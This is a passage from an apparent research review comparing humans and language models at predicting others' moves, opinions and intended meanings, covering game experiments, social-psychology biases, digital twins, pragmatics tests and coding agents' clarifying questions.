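GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. As the program's level rose, GPT-5's scores rose, people's fell slightly, and DeepSeek's fell steeply. Having DeepSeek predict first made its decline less steep but didn't improve its overall score.

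Sohail and colleagues also used each player's moves to estimate what level of opponent the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 adjusted correctly to all three programs. People adjusted well to level 0 and partly to level 1, but not to level 2. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to leave out the 45% of rounds in which no level stood out. Players who adjusted correctly more often didn't reliably score higher, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's advantage comes from judging its opponent's level.

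### Telling strategies apart when the scores are equal

People and GPT-5 earned nearly the same in the inspection game, but this doesn't show that they played in the same way. To find out, Sohail and colleagues fitted several cognitive models, which are formulas that predict a player's next choice from the earlier rounds. Three of them describe how the employee might learn:

- Reinforcement learning: she repeats whatever has paid off, without thinking about the employer.
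- Fictitious play: she estimates how likely the employer is to skip the inspection, based on what it has done.
- Influence play: she also considers how her own last choice will change what the employer expects of her.

The last two share a formula. Let $P$ be her estimate that the employer won't inspect. After each round she updates it:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \eta\,(O - P) + \kappa\,(W - E)$$

Here $O$ is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if it did, $W$ is 1 if she worked and 0 if she shirked, and $E$ is her estimate of the probability the employer gave to her working. The weights $\eta$ and $\kappa$ determine how strongly she reacts to each kind of surprise. If $\kappa$ is 0, the formula describes fictitious play.

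Suppose $P$ is 0.5, the employer doesn't inspect, and $\eta$ is 0.3. Under fictitious play, her estimate rises to 0.65 whether she worked or shirked. Now suppose $\kappa$ is 0.1 and $E$ is 0.2, the value the researchers' equations give in this situation. Her estimate rises to 0.73 if she worked, because the employer now has less reason to inspect, but only to 0.63 if she shirked. Over 150 rounds, such differences produce a pattern in the order of her choices, even if her total payoff is the same.

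Influence play was the formula that best fitted the choices of people and GPT-5, and also those of GPT-4.1 when it predicted its opponent's move first. These three still played differently. GPT-4.1, predicting first, switched between working and shirking in 70% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 and 46% for people. For DeepSeek, the best-fitting formula changed from reinforcement learning to fictitious play when it had to predict.

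The formula that fits a player best may still describe that player badly, so Sohail and colleagues let each fitted formula play the game itself. The formula fitted to people closely reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and what they earned. The one fitted to GPT-5 switched 43% of the time instead of 53%. The one fitted to DeepSeek choosing directly chose to work in 66% of rounds, while the real DeepSeek hardly ever did. The fact that the other formulas fitted DeepSeek even worse does not show that it was using reinforcement learning.

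In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write and improve small programs that predicted players' moves in rock-paper-scissors, instead of choosing the formulas in advance. In 300-round games, 411 people and four models faced the same 15 computer opponents. GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models won more often than people, mainly because they spotted the opponents' patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates.

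With simplicity taken into account, the program that best described people tracked how often the opponent played each move. The program for Gemini also tracked which moves tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even more detailed record. None of the programs included the possibility that the opponent was predicting the player in return. The models' advantage in this study therefore seems to come from better record-keeping rather than deeper reasoning about another mind.

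This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's success against the level-2 program. The opponents may explain the difference, since many of those used by Wang and colleagues followed fixed patterns that a player could beat without thinking about being predicted. Their method also favoured simple programs, so it could have missed some deeper reasoning.

### First guesses and learning from feedback

Neither rock-paper-scissors study shows that models are better than people at predicting people, because all the opponents were programs. The programs in Sohail and colleagues' version kept to one level of reasoning for 40 rounds, whereas a person may get bored, change her approach or play a favourite move. The employer in the inspection game was somewhat more realistic because its formula came from earlier human data, but GPT-5 did no better than people in that game.

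The comparison also favoured the models, which saw a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three or four seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have strengthened the comparison.

Models misjudge opponents in the guessing game but outplay people in the repeated games. These results are consistent because the games test different abilities. A first guess depends on what a model already assumes about people in general. In a repeated game, a poor assumption matters less because each round provides evidence about the particular opponent. For example, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that earlier models started the guessing game with shallower reasoning than people, but their guesses moved towards 0 over repeated rounds, much as people's do.

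The choice of models also explains part of the contrast. Alekseenko and colleagues didn't test GPT-5, which did best in rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5's first guess against humans in Kim's experiment was 21.8, close to the best guess against Nagel's undergraduates. The same model can apparently both make a good first guess about people and learn quickly from a program's moves.

Not every model learns from feedback. In Wang and colleagues' study, the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found little sign of learning in small Qwen 2.5 models. The models played a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and can put some into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains from contributions but each player earns more by keeping her tokens. People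 start by contributing about half and give less over time, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. A player may keep contributing out of generosity even when she expects the others to stop, so the game doesn't test prediction alone.

Researchers have yet to test whether strong models learn as quickly from people as from programs. The guessing game would suit this well. Researchers could show GPT-5 a real group's guesses after each round, ask it to predict the next average, and give human forecasters the same record and as much time as they like. If GPT-5 still predicted better than the forecasters, its advantage would extend to predicting people. If not, its earlier advantage probably came from having a better record or from facing opponents as regular as a program.

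## Predicting the opinions of groups and individuals

Guesses about people's opinions are easy to check against surveys. People make such guesses constantly, and psychologists have measured their errors for decades. Language models make some of the same errors and a few that people don't.

### How far apart the parties are

Americans place the Democratic and Republican parties further apart than the parties' supporters place themselves. One explanation is the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that Kahneman and Tversky described in the 1970s. Someone asked what a group is like thinks of whatever distinguishes it from other groups, then overestimates how common that is. An attribute $a$ is representative of group $X^+$, compared with group $X^-$, if this ratio is high:

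$$\frac{P(a \mid X^+)}{P(a \mid X^-)}$$

About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Red hair comes to mind when people picture the Irish, although about 90% of Irish people don't have it. A stereotype like this exaggerates a real difference.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested six models for this error. They took ten questions from a long-running US election survey, in which people place both themselves and the two parties on a scale, usually of seven points. On health insurance, for instance, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. The researchers treated the average of Republicans' answers about themselves as the true Republican position, did the same for Democrats, and asked the models where each party stands. They measured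 exaggeration with a number, $\gamma$:

$$\text{predicted position} = \text{own position} + \gamma \times (\text{own position} - \text{other party's position})$$

Suppose Democrats average 3.5 and Republicans 4.5. The last column shows where each value of $\gamma$ would put the Republicans:

| | $\gamma$ | Predicted Republican position |
|---|---|---|
| No exaggeration | 0 | 4.5 |
| People | 0.44 | 4.9 |
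| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.76 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.86 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 6.2 |

The models err in the same direction as people, but by more. The size of the difference is uncertain because $\gamma$ varied a lot between questions (its standard deviation for people was 1.16). With only ten questions, the gap between people and Llama 3 could easily be due to chance.

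The standard of truth is also a problem, because the survey asks where the *party* stands, but Jeoung and colleagues compare the answers with the views of its supporters. If the politicians are further apart than their voters, some of the apparent exaggeration is accurate. That might explain why models give more extreme answers than people do, since much of what people write about parties is about politicians.

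Warning the models about the heuristic helped the older ones. On a measure of how much weight a party's most distinctive answer gets relative to its real frequency, GPT-4's score fell from 115 to 27, compared with 18 in the survey data. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 scored about 11 without a warning, so they showed no excess on this measure.

### Agreement with oneself

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) tested whether people overestimate how many others would make the same choice as they do. They asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Sixty per cent agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would do so, while those who refused estimated 33%.

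The students who agreed were almost exactly right, so nearly all the error came from those who didn't. Ross and colleagues use "false consensus" to mean the gap between the two groups' estimates, here 29 percentage points, so it doesn't require everyone to overestimate how many people agree with them. In one of their questionnaire studies, 80% of students preferred writing a term paper alone to writing it in a group, but those students estimated that only 67% did.

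Some gap is also reasonable. A student who knows nothing about her peers can treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she initially considers every possible share of wearers equally likely, then by Bayes' rule she should estimate two thirds if she would wear the sign and one third if she wouldn't. This gap of 33 points is larger than the one in the experiment. Real students know more about each other, so their ideal gap would be smaller. It is harder to defend the extra weight people still give their own choice when they have other statistics about the group.

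Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave the four stories from the 1977 questionnaire to four models of early 2024. Besides the term paper, the stories involve letting a supermarket use a film of you in an advertisement, paying or contesting a speeding ticket, and voting on money for space exploration. The models played 40 student characters but nearly always made the same choice, which left no second group to compare. The researchers therefore told the model which option it had chosen and asked how many people would agree. These are the gaps in percentage points:

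| Story | People in 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Speeding ticket | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Space programme | 8.9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |
| Average | 17.2 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

(For the space programme, Choi and colleagues print 17.2 as the human gap, but that is the 1977 average over all four stories.)

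All four models erred in the same direction as people, though on average less strongly. But their errors did not fall on the same items as people's. People showed their smallest gap on the space programme, where GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 showed their largest. Four stories are too few to say much about a pattern, but these results don't meet the definition of a humanlike error.

Choi and colleagues also reversed the effect in all four models on the supermarket story simply by adding an argument for the option the model had supposedly rejected. Claude's gap went from 25.5 to −29.5, so it now predicted that most people would disagree with the choice attributed to it. A passage unrelated to the story raised LLaMA 2's gap from 1 to 37. Reasoning before answering nearly removed GPT-4's gap on the space programme but increased Claude's from 9 to 16.

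These models may have had no view of their own to project and may have been estimating from whatever the prompt mentioned. A choice that the researchers imposed isn't really the model's choice, although the effect also appeared in the few cases where a model's free choices were split. GPT-4o is a better example of a model taking itself as typical, because its forecasts of people's gambles closely followed what it would have picked itself.

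Famous experiments are a further difficulty because models may have read about them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, often after stating the right answer. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under either prompt.

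Memorization probably explains little of that table. Choi and colleagues reused false-consensus stories that have been in print since 1977, but a model that simply reproduced the published results should have shown gaps closer to the human ones.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much others differ from them. In a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, students rated the average student 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than they rated themselves. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), Liu, Shang and colleagues had ten newer models play the students. The typical gap was in the same direction but only 0.63 points. This suggests that newer models underestimate how much students misjudge each other.

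### The opinion behind an assigned essay

People also misjudge opinions when they have someone's own words in front of them. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some readers learned that the writer had been free to pick a side, others that the exam question had dictated it. All of them then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him):

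| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question chose it | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If readers had treated an assigned side as uninformative, the two figures in the second row would be about equal. Knowing about the assignment only halved the difference.

The ratings behind the average of 44.1 varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 12, compared with 3 to 4 in the other three groups. Some readers apparently took the essay nearly at face value, while others ignored it because of the instructions. Readers who were friendlier to Castro also tended to see the writer as friendlier to him, with a correlation of 0.50, which looks like false consensus. But the group had only ten readers, so the correlation could be due to chance.

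Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had missed the instructions or doubted the story, so they ran two more experiments. They concluded that people do take into account that a writer was assigned a position, but perhaps not as much as a rational analysis would require. How much they should is debatable, because a reader who thinks believers write better defences can reasonably infer something about a writer's opinion from an assigned essay, though these essays were deliberately mediocre.

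Nobody seems to have published this experiment with language models as the readers. The closest test is in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which describes a controversial action and casts the model as either the person who did it or an observer. The model then chooses whether to attribute the action to character or circumstances. It shows the most bias if it attributes its own actions to circumstances and other people's to character.

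That is a different error from the one Jones and Harris found. A model could get a perfect score by citing circumstances in both roles and still infer that a student who was told to defend Castro supported him. Moral judgments don't show whether a model makes that error either. As its title indicates, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that models can judge an act much as people do while attributing different motives to the person who did it.

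The essay experiment would be inexpensive to run on a model. Given what Bose found, researchers should choose a topic other than Castro and avoid mentioning psychology. They should also ask the model separately what the writer believes and what most readers would conclude.

### Too little variety within a group

The free choices that Choi and colleagues had to discard show another problem. Each model played 40 students, half of them Korean and half European American, with equal numbers of men and women. Here is the share of characters who made the more common choice, next to the Stanford students of 1977:

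| Story | Students | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Supermarket | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Speeding ticket | 54% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Space programme | 60% | 78% | 100% | 78% | 100% |

In 12 of the 16 cases, every character a model played gave the same answer, but that answer could differ between models. Every student that GPT-4 or LLaMA 2 played would let the supermarket use the film, while every student that Claude or Mixtral played would refuse. People also tend to see members of other groups as more alike than they are, but few would expect all 40 students to make the same choice.

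The researchers had switched off randomness in the models' answers, so any variety had to come from a character's name, gender and nationality. Switching it back on would produce more varied answers, but the added variety would be random, whereas people hold their particular views for reasons connected with the rest of their lives.

This problem is well known from opinion surveys. Liu, Shang and colleagues cite several comparisons of models with survey respondents, among them James Bisbee and others (2024) and Angelina Wang and others (2025). Together, these studies found that models' answers vary too little and distort the links between who people are and what they say.

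Flattening makes stereotyping worse. In the earlier example, the two parties' averages were one point apart. If opinions within each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, a randomly chosen Democrat will be more conservative than a randomly chosen Republican about 32% of the time. If a model exaggerates both parties' positions as much as GPT-4 did the Republicans', which puts the averages 2.8 points apart, and also halves the spread within each party, that figure drops below 1%. Conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans, who are a large part of any real electorate, are then almost absent from the model's predictions.

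### Right about the average, wrong about the person

A model can get a group's average exactly right and still be wrong about nearly everyone in it. Suppose five people answer a question on a seven-point scale, and three models try to predict their answers:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve | Average | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
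| Model B | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Model C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.8 |

All three models get the average right, but the only individual answer each gets exactly right is Chloe's. Model A gives everyone the same answer. Model B's answers vary exactly as much as the real ones, but it assigns them to the wrong people, and their correlation with the real answers is zero. Model C's answers are too close together, but their correlation with the real answers is 0.99, so they closely track the differences between people.

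Model B's errors are also larger than Model A's. A predictor that can't tell individuals apart makes smaller errors by guessing the average for everyone than by varying its guesses as much as real opinions vary. Too little variation is a fault in a simulated population, but guessing the average can be a sensible way to hedge when predicting one person. No single score rewards both realistic variation and this kind of hedging.

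To create a digital twin, a researcher gives a model one person's answers to many earlier questions and asks it to answer new ones as that person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared several recent models on 17 tasks, and their average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. The best two came close to the 71.72% that Olivier Toubia and others had reported earlier.

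Whether 72% is good depends on how accurate predictions could be without knowing the person. If accuracy means one minus the average absolute error divided by the scale's range, Model A would score 67% on the five people above. On a yes-or-no question where 70% of people say yes, predicting "yes" for everyone would score 70%.

On every task, the twins' predictions also tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. This resembles Model C, but any cautious forecaster with incomplete information, human or model, will show the same pattern, because the people with the most extreme answers are extreme partly for reasons the forecaster can't see.

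Some of the twins' other errors were harder to excuse. In one task, participants predict a series of random events in which one outcome is more likely than the others. The best strategy is to predict that outcome every time, but many people vary their predictions to match the odds. Only 30% of the human participants chose the best strategy, while every model did, even when given a detailed record of each person's answers.

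Twins' predictions about groups weren't reliable either. The human participants had shown 16 cognitive biases, such as continuing with a failing project because of money already spent. Gemma-4-31B reproduced 5 of the 16, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, and the other four models fell in between. In the task about money already spent, every model except V4-Flash showed the reverse of the human effect. These results fit Binz and colleagues' finding that personal details hardly improved predictions of what participants would do.

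Like language models, people predict groups better than individuals. In the review that Epley describes, people guessed a group's average rating of them far more accurately than they guessed each member's rating. A digital twin seems less human when it has read hundreds of someone's answers and still gives the textbook solution on her behalf.

*SUITE*, by Zhenze Mo and others in the 2026 workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues, tests whether a model can predict one person's moral judgments from that person's past comments. The cases where the person disagrees with the majority matter most. If nine people in ten condemn a behaviour, a model that expects everyone to condemn it will be right about nine of them without learning anything from their comments.

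### Predicting the results of experiments

Models have been most clearly successful at predicting averages. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants. In such experiments, groups see different material, such as two versions of a message, and then answer the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to each version and used the difference between the simulated averages to predict the effect.

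In a 2026 *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, GPT-4's predictions of experimental results correlated 0.85 with the real results across 476 effects. Human forecasters did no better, and on some comparisons did worse. Memorization can't explain all of this accuracy, because many of the experiments came out after GPT-4's training data ended. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, warned in response that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people.

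The result is impressive for a model from 2023, and it shows why a model can misjudge individuals and still forecast a group well. An experiment's effect is the difference between two groups' averages. If GPT-4 makes its simulated Americans too liberal or too similar, but equally so in both groups, subtracting one average from the other cancels much of the error.

Newer models did much worse in the study by Liu, Shang and colleagues. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, has models take part in 12 classic experiments, including the one on false consensus, and then runs the original statistical tests on the answers. The simulated participants showed no effect or the opposite effect in half of the comparisons where people had shown an effect in one direction. Of the effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human size.

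The results conflict partly because they rest on different measures. A correlation of 0.85 means that GPT-4 was good at telling larger effects from smaller ones and positive from negative. The correlation would be just as high if every predicted effect were three times too large, but HumanStudy-Bench would count those predictions as misses.

The experiments also differ in that several of the classic ones depend on people making a mistake, and a model that doesn't make the mistake can't reproduce the effect. In one problem about a disease outbreak, people switch from the safe option to the risky one when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. The simulated participants often took the safe option both times. A model that only has to guess how Americans will react to a political message doesn't face this difficulty. The ten models were also mostly small or inexpensive,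 such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest models might do better.

More detailed characters didn't solve the problem. Telling the models to act as human participants made no overall difference. Adding age, gender and background raised agreement with the human findings by about three percentage points, and adding a life story brought no further gain on average. The life stories improved agreement on 15 of the 45 hypotheses and reduced it on 11, so a researcher who tried them on a single experiment could easily have been misled. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly concludes that simulated respondents sometimes approximate real ones but are unreliable.

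Training models on real responses looks more promising than giving them more detailed descriptions of people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. In studies that their best model had not seen, its predictions were 36% better aligned with the distribution of people's answers. The training therefore improved what models without it do worst, which is predicting distributions. The result doesn't show that the model can predict which person holds which view, because Model B, whose distribution is perfect, would have passed the same test.

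## Working out what a speaker or user wants

People rarely spell out everything they want. A guest who remarks that it's cold may want the window closed, and someone asking for help with a program may forget to mention the error message. The listener has to infer the rest from the situation and what she assumes about the speaker. Linguists call this side of language pragmatics. Psychologists have tested people's grasp of it with short stories, and researchers now give these stories to language models too. Chatbots and coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) face the same problem whenever a user's request leaves something out.

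### Hints, irony and evasive answers

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, compared seven models with 374 people on multiple-choice questions about what speakers mean. In one story, Nate is heading for the door when his wife gestures towards an overflowing garbage bag and asks whether he is going out. The possible answers were roughly these:

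- She is asking him to take the garbage out.
- She is curious about his plans.
- She would like him to bring friends home.
- She would like him to see more of the family.

The first answer is right, and the second is a literal reading of what she said. The other two are based only on words or themes in the story. Each wrong answer represents a different kind of mistake, so the researchers could compare errors as well as scores.

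OpenAI's text-davinci-002, released in 2022, was the model most like people. It beat chance on every kind of question and came close to people on some. The models had the most trouble with irony, evasive answers and jokes. Text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55% of the time. When people were wrong, they usually chose the literal answer. So did text-davinci-002, though it chose literal answers more often than people did. On questions about hints, irony, evasive answers and metaphors, it also tended to give the right answer a lower probability when more people got the question wrong. These errors nearly meet both conditions for a humanlike error.

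The model may still have reached its answers differently from people. It and the two next-best models did reasonably well on most kinds of question even when Hu and colleagues shuffled the story's words. The researchers expect that shuffling would confuse people, but didn't test this.

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, tested the same model on six tasks from psychology, a set they call EPITOME:

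| Task | text-davinci-002 | People |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 74% | 83% |
| Beliefs about beliefs, up to seven levels deep | 73% | 84% |
| Characters' feelings in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Why someone said something untrue, such as a white lie | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | 50% | 63% |
| What "some" implies (two versions) | 25% and 45% | 59% and 73% |

The last two tasks require the listener to consider what the speaker knows. In one story, a character in a room with a broken heater says that it's cold. If she doesn't know the heater is broken, she may be asking someone to turn it on, but if she does, she is probably just complaining. The model treated every such remark as a request. People weren't very accurate either, but they were less likely to hear a request when the speaker knew the heater was broken.

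The model's errors with "some" overlapped only partly with people's. David has ordered three pizzas and says that some of them have cheese in the crust. If he has looked at all three, he implies that not all of them do. If he has looked at only two, he can't imply anything about the third. People inferred "not all" in both cases, perhaps because "some" could refer to just the pizzas he had looked at. The model inferred it only when David had not looked at all three, the reverse of the correct pattern.

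Later models have largely caught up with people on the questions used by Hu and colleagues. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025), GPT-4o still did worse than people on irony, whether it answered immediately or reasoned first. It matched them when the prompt summarised a theory by the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative and look for a hidden meaning when her words seem false or irrelevant. Just naming the theory improved larger models' overall scores by one to three percentage points, so these models already had some knowledge of it.

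Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave nearly all of these questions to newer models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 97% and 100% on six of the seven kinds, including irony and white lies, with its built-in reasoning off or at a minimum. The questions have been public for years, so it may have seen some of them in training. But the researchers also wrote new questions about dialogue from a television comedy, and here are the scores for the English ones:

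| | Ten native speakers | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 85% | 95% | 85% | 48% |
| Evasive or otherwise odd replies | 79% | 87% | 65% | 47% |
| Choosing the punchline | 66% | 78% | 62% | 27% |

Gemini did better than people on all three, and it also did better on two of the three in a Chinese version based on a different series. Transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are easy to find online, which may have helped Gemini, particularly with the punchlines.

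Cao and colleagues emphasise that the models' errors were more literal than people's. In English, 54% of the models' wrong answers about irony were literal, compared with 45% of people's. In Chinese, the figures were 76% and 15%. But these percentages combine eight models, and the weaker ones made most of the mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how Gemini goes wrong. The Chinese figure for people is based on only about 20 wrong answers. Prompting the models to consider the speaker's state of mind made their errors less literal, but they often just chose a different wrong answer.

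Even strong models can be too literal when a sentence has a precise logical meaning. Suppose you aren't hungry and someone tells you, "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven," but the oven is empty. Most people would say the speaker was wrong. In textbook logic, the sentence is true because its "if" part is false. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed the textbook rule where people relied on context.

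### White lies in long conversations

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tests models on white lies in 100 conversations averaging more than 30 turns. In one, Jamey tells Marithza that he prefers casual restaurants and finds upscale ones expensive. Pearl, who missed this, later suggests trying a new Italian restaurant at the weekend. Jamey replies that he has to work. When asked why Jamey said this, a model should answer that he wanted to decline without making Pearl feel bad about her choice.

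People picked the right motive 95% of the time. After reasoning step by step, DeepSeek-V3 did so 75% of the time and GPT-4o 54%. When the models had to explain the motive in their own words, a judging model accepted only 26% of DeepSeek-V3's answers and 17% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was right about polite excuses like Jamey's only a quarter of the time, but it was always right about lies that keep up a child's belief in something like Santa Claus.

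The gap between models and people is probably smaller than these figures indicate. Twelve people took the test on 15 of the conversations, and they saw all the questions about a conversation together. Some of those questions state the speaker's motive, for instance by asking who knows that the speaker wants to spare someone's feelings, so people could use them to answer the others. The models were given one question at a time.

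Some of the answers are also debatable. Jamey never says that he is free at the weekend, so a reader who believes him has missed a likely motive but hasn't contradicted anything in the conversation. DeepSeek-V3 recognised an excuse as a lie 79% of the time when the conversation revealed that it was false, but 35% of the time when the conversation left this open. GPT-4 was similarly reluctant to assume what a speaker knew in the faux pas stories.

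Liu and colleagues analyse the models' wrong answers but not people's, so we can't tell whether people make the same mistakes. Short stories about white lies are easy for current models. In one that Hu and colleagues used, Henry switches off the television and picks up a textbook just before his mother comes in, then tells her that he has been reading. Gemini 3.5 Flash got every such story right in the English version, and Llama 3.3 got 90% right. Llama 3.3 did much worse on the long conversations, which suggests that scattered or incomplete evidence causes more trouble than the idea of a white lie.

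### Speakers who think they are clear

When someone misunderstands a remark, the speaker is often partly to blame. In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had people say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one of two meanings. Speakers overestimated how often listeners understood them. People who overheard a speaker and knew which meaning she intended did not overestimate her success in the same way, so knowing the intended meaning wasn't enough to cause the error. Trying to convey the meaning seems to have made it feel clearer.

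The problem is worse in writing. In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger and others had people send each other sarcastic and serious statements. Senders expected recipients to tell which was which about 78% of the time, whether they wrote or spoke. Recipients were right 73% of the time when they heard the sender's voice, but only 56% of the time by email, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

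In conversation, people make up for much of this by asking. Mark Dingemanse and others recorded informal conversations in 12 languages for *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015). Someone said something like "Who?" or "What do you mean?" about once every 1.4 minutes.

Someone typing a request to an assistant is much like Kruger's email senders. She knows what she means, the assistant can't hear her tone, and she probably overestimates how clear she has been. A good human colleague would often need to ask her to clarify.

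### Coding agents that seldom ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents ask such questions. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of real software bugs, leaving out important details. Agents received either the full report or the short one and could question a simulated user, another model that had the full report. Ideally, an agent would ask questions about every short report and none of the full ones.

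The prompt either mentioned neutrally that the agent could ask questions or said that asking was critical to success. This is how often agents failed to ask about a short report, and how often they asked about a full one:

| Model | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
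| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when encouraged to ask questions. Llama asked about nearly everything, and DeepSeek, oddly, almost stopped asking. Even with a neutral prompt, Llama asked slightly more often about full reports (46%) than about short ones (43%), so whether it asked had little to do with what was missing.

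All six agents fixed more bugs when they had to ask questions than when they had only the short report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama reached 54% of its own. The better agents also asked better questions. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first, then asked roughly four questions per bug, mostly about what the user expected the program to do. Qwen asked six, including some about things it could have looked up.

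Not asking isn't always a mistake. Qwen sometimes filled in the missing details correctly from what it already knew, perhaps because it had seen these well-known bugs in training. The simulated user was unusually patient. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also didn't test human programmers, who might fail to ask some of the same questions.

More recent agents still often fail to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when the model decides whether to ask.

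Agents can also ask for instructions too often. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let six agents run for two weeks with their own email accounts and found that they tended to request detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Technical faults may explain some of this. An agent with no particular task also has an obvious reason to ask for one, unlike an agent given a bug to fix, whose instructions at least look complete.

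### Settling on a reading too early

A model that doesn't ask for clarification can still revise its answer when the user adds information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and others tested how well 15 models do this. They split complete requests, such as a programming task, into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. The models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the complete request at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original request, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

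The models that Laban and others tested often guessed the missing details in the first few turns, produced a full answer and then relied on it too much when new details contradicted it. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than when they got all the details at once, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next. The error seems brittle, because the same information led to different answers depending on how the user delivered it. People also adjust too little from a first impression, but Laban and others didn't give people the task, and the models in the study are no longer the newest.

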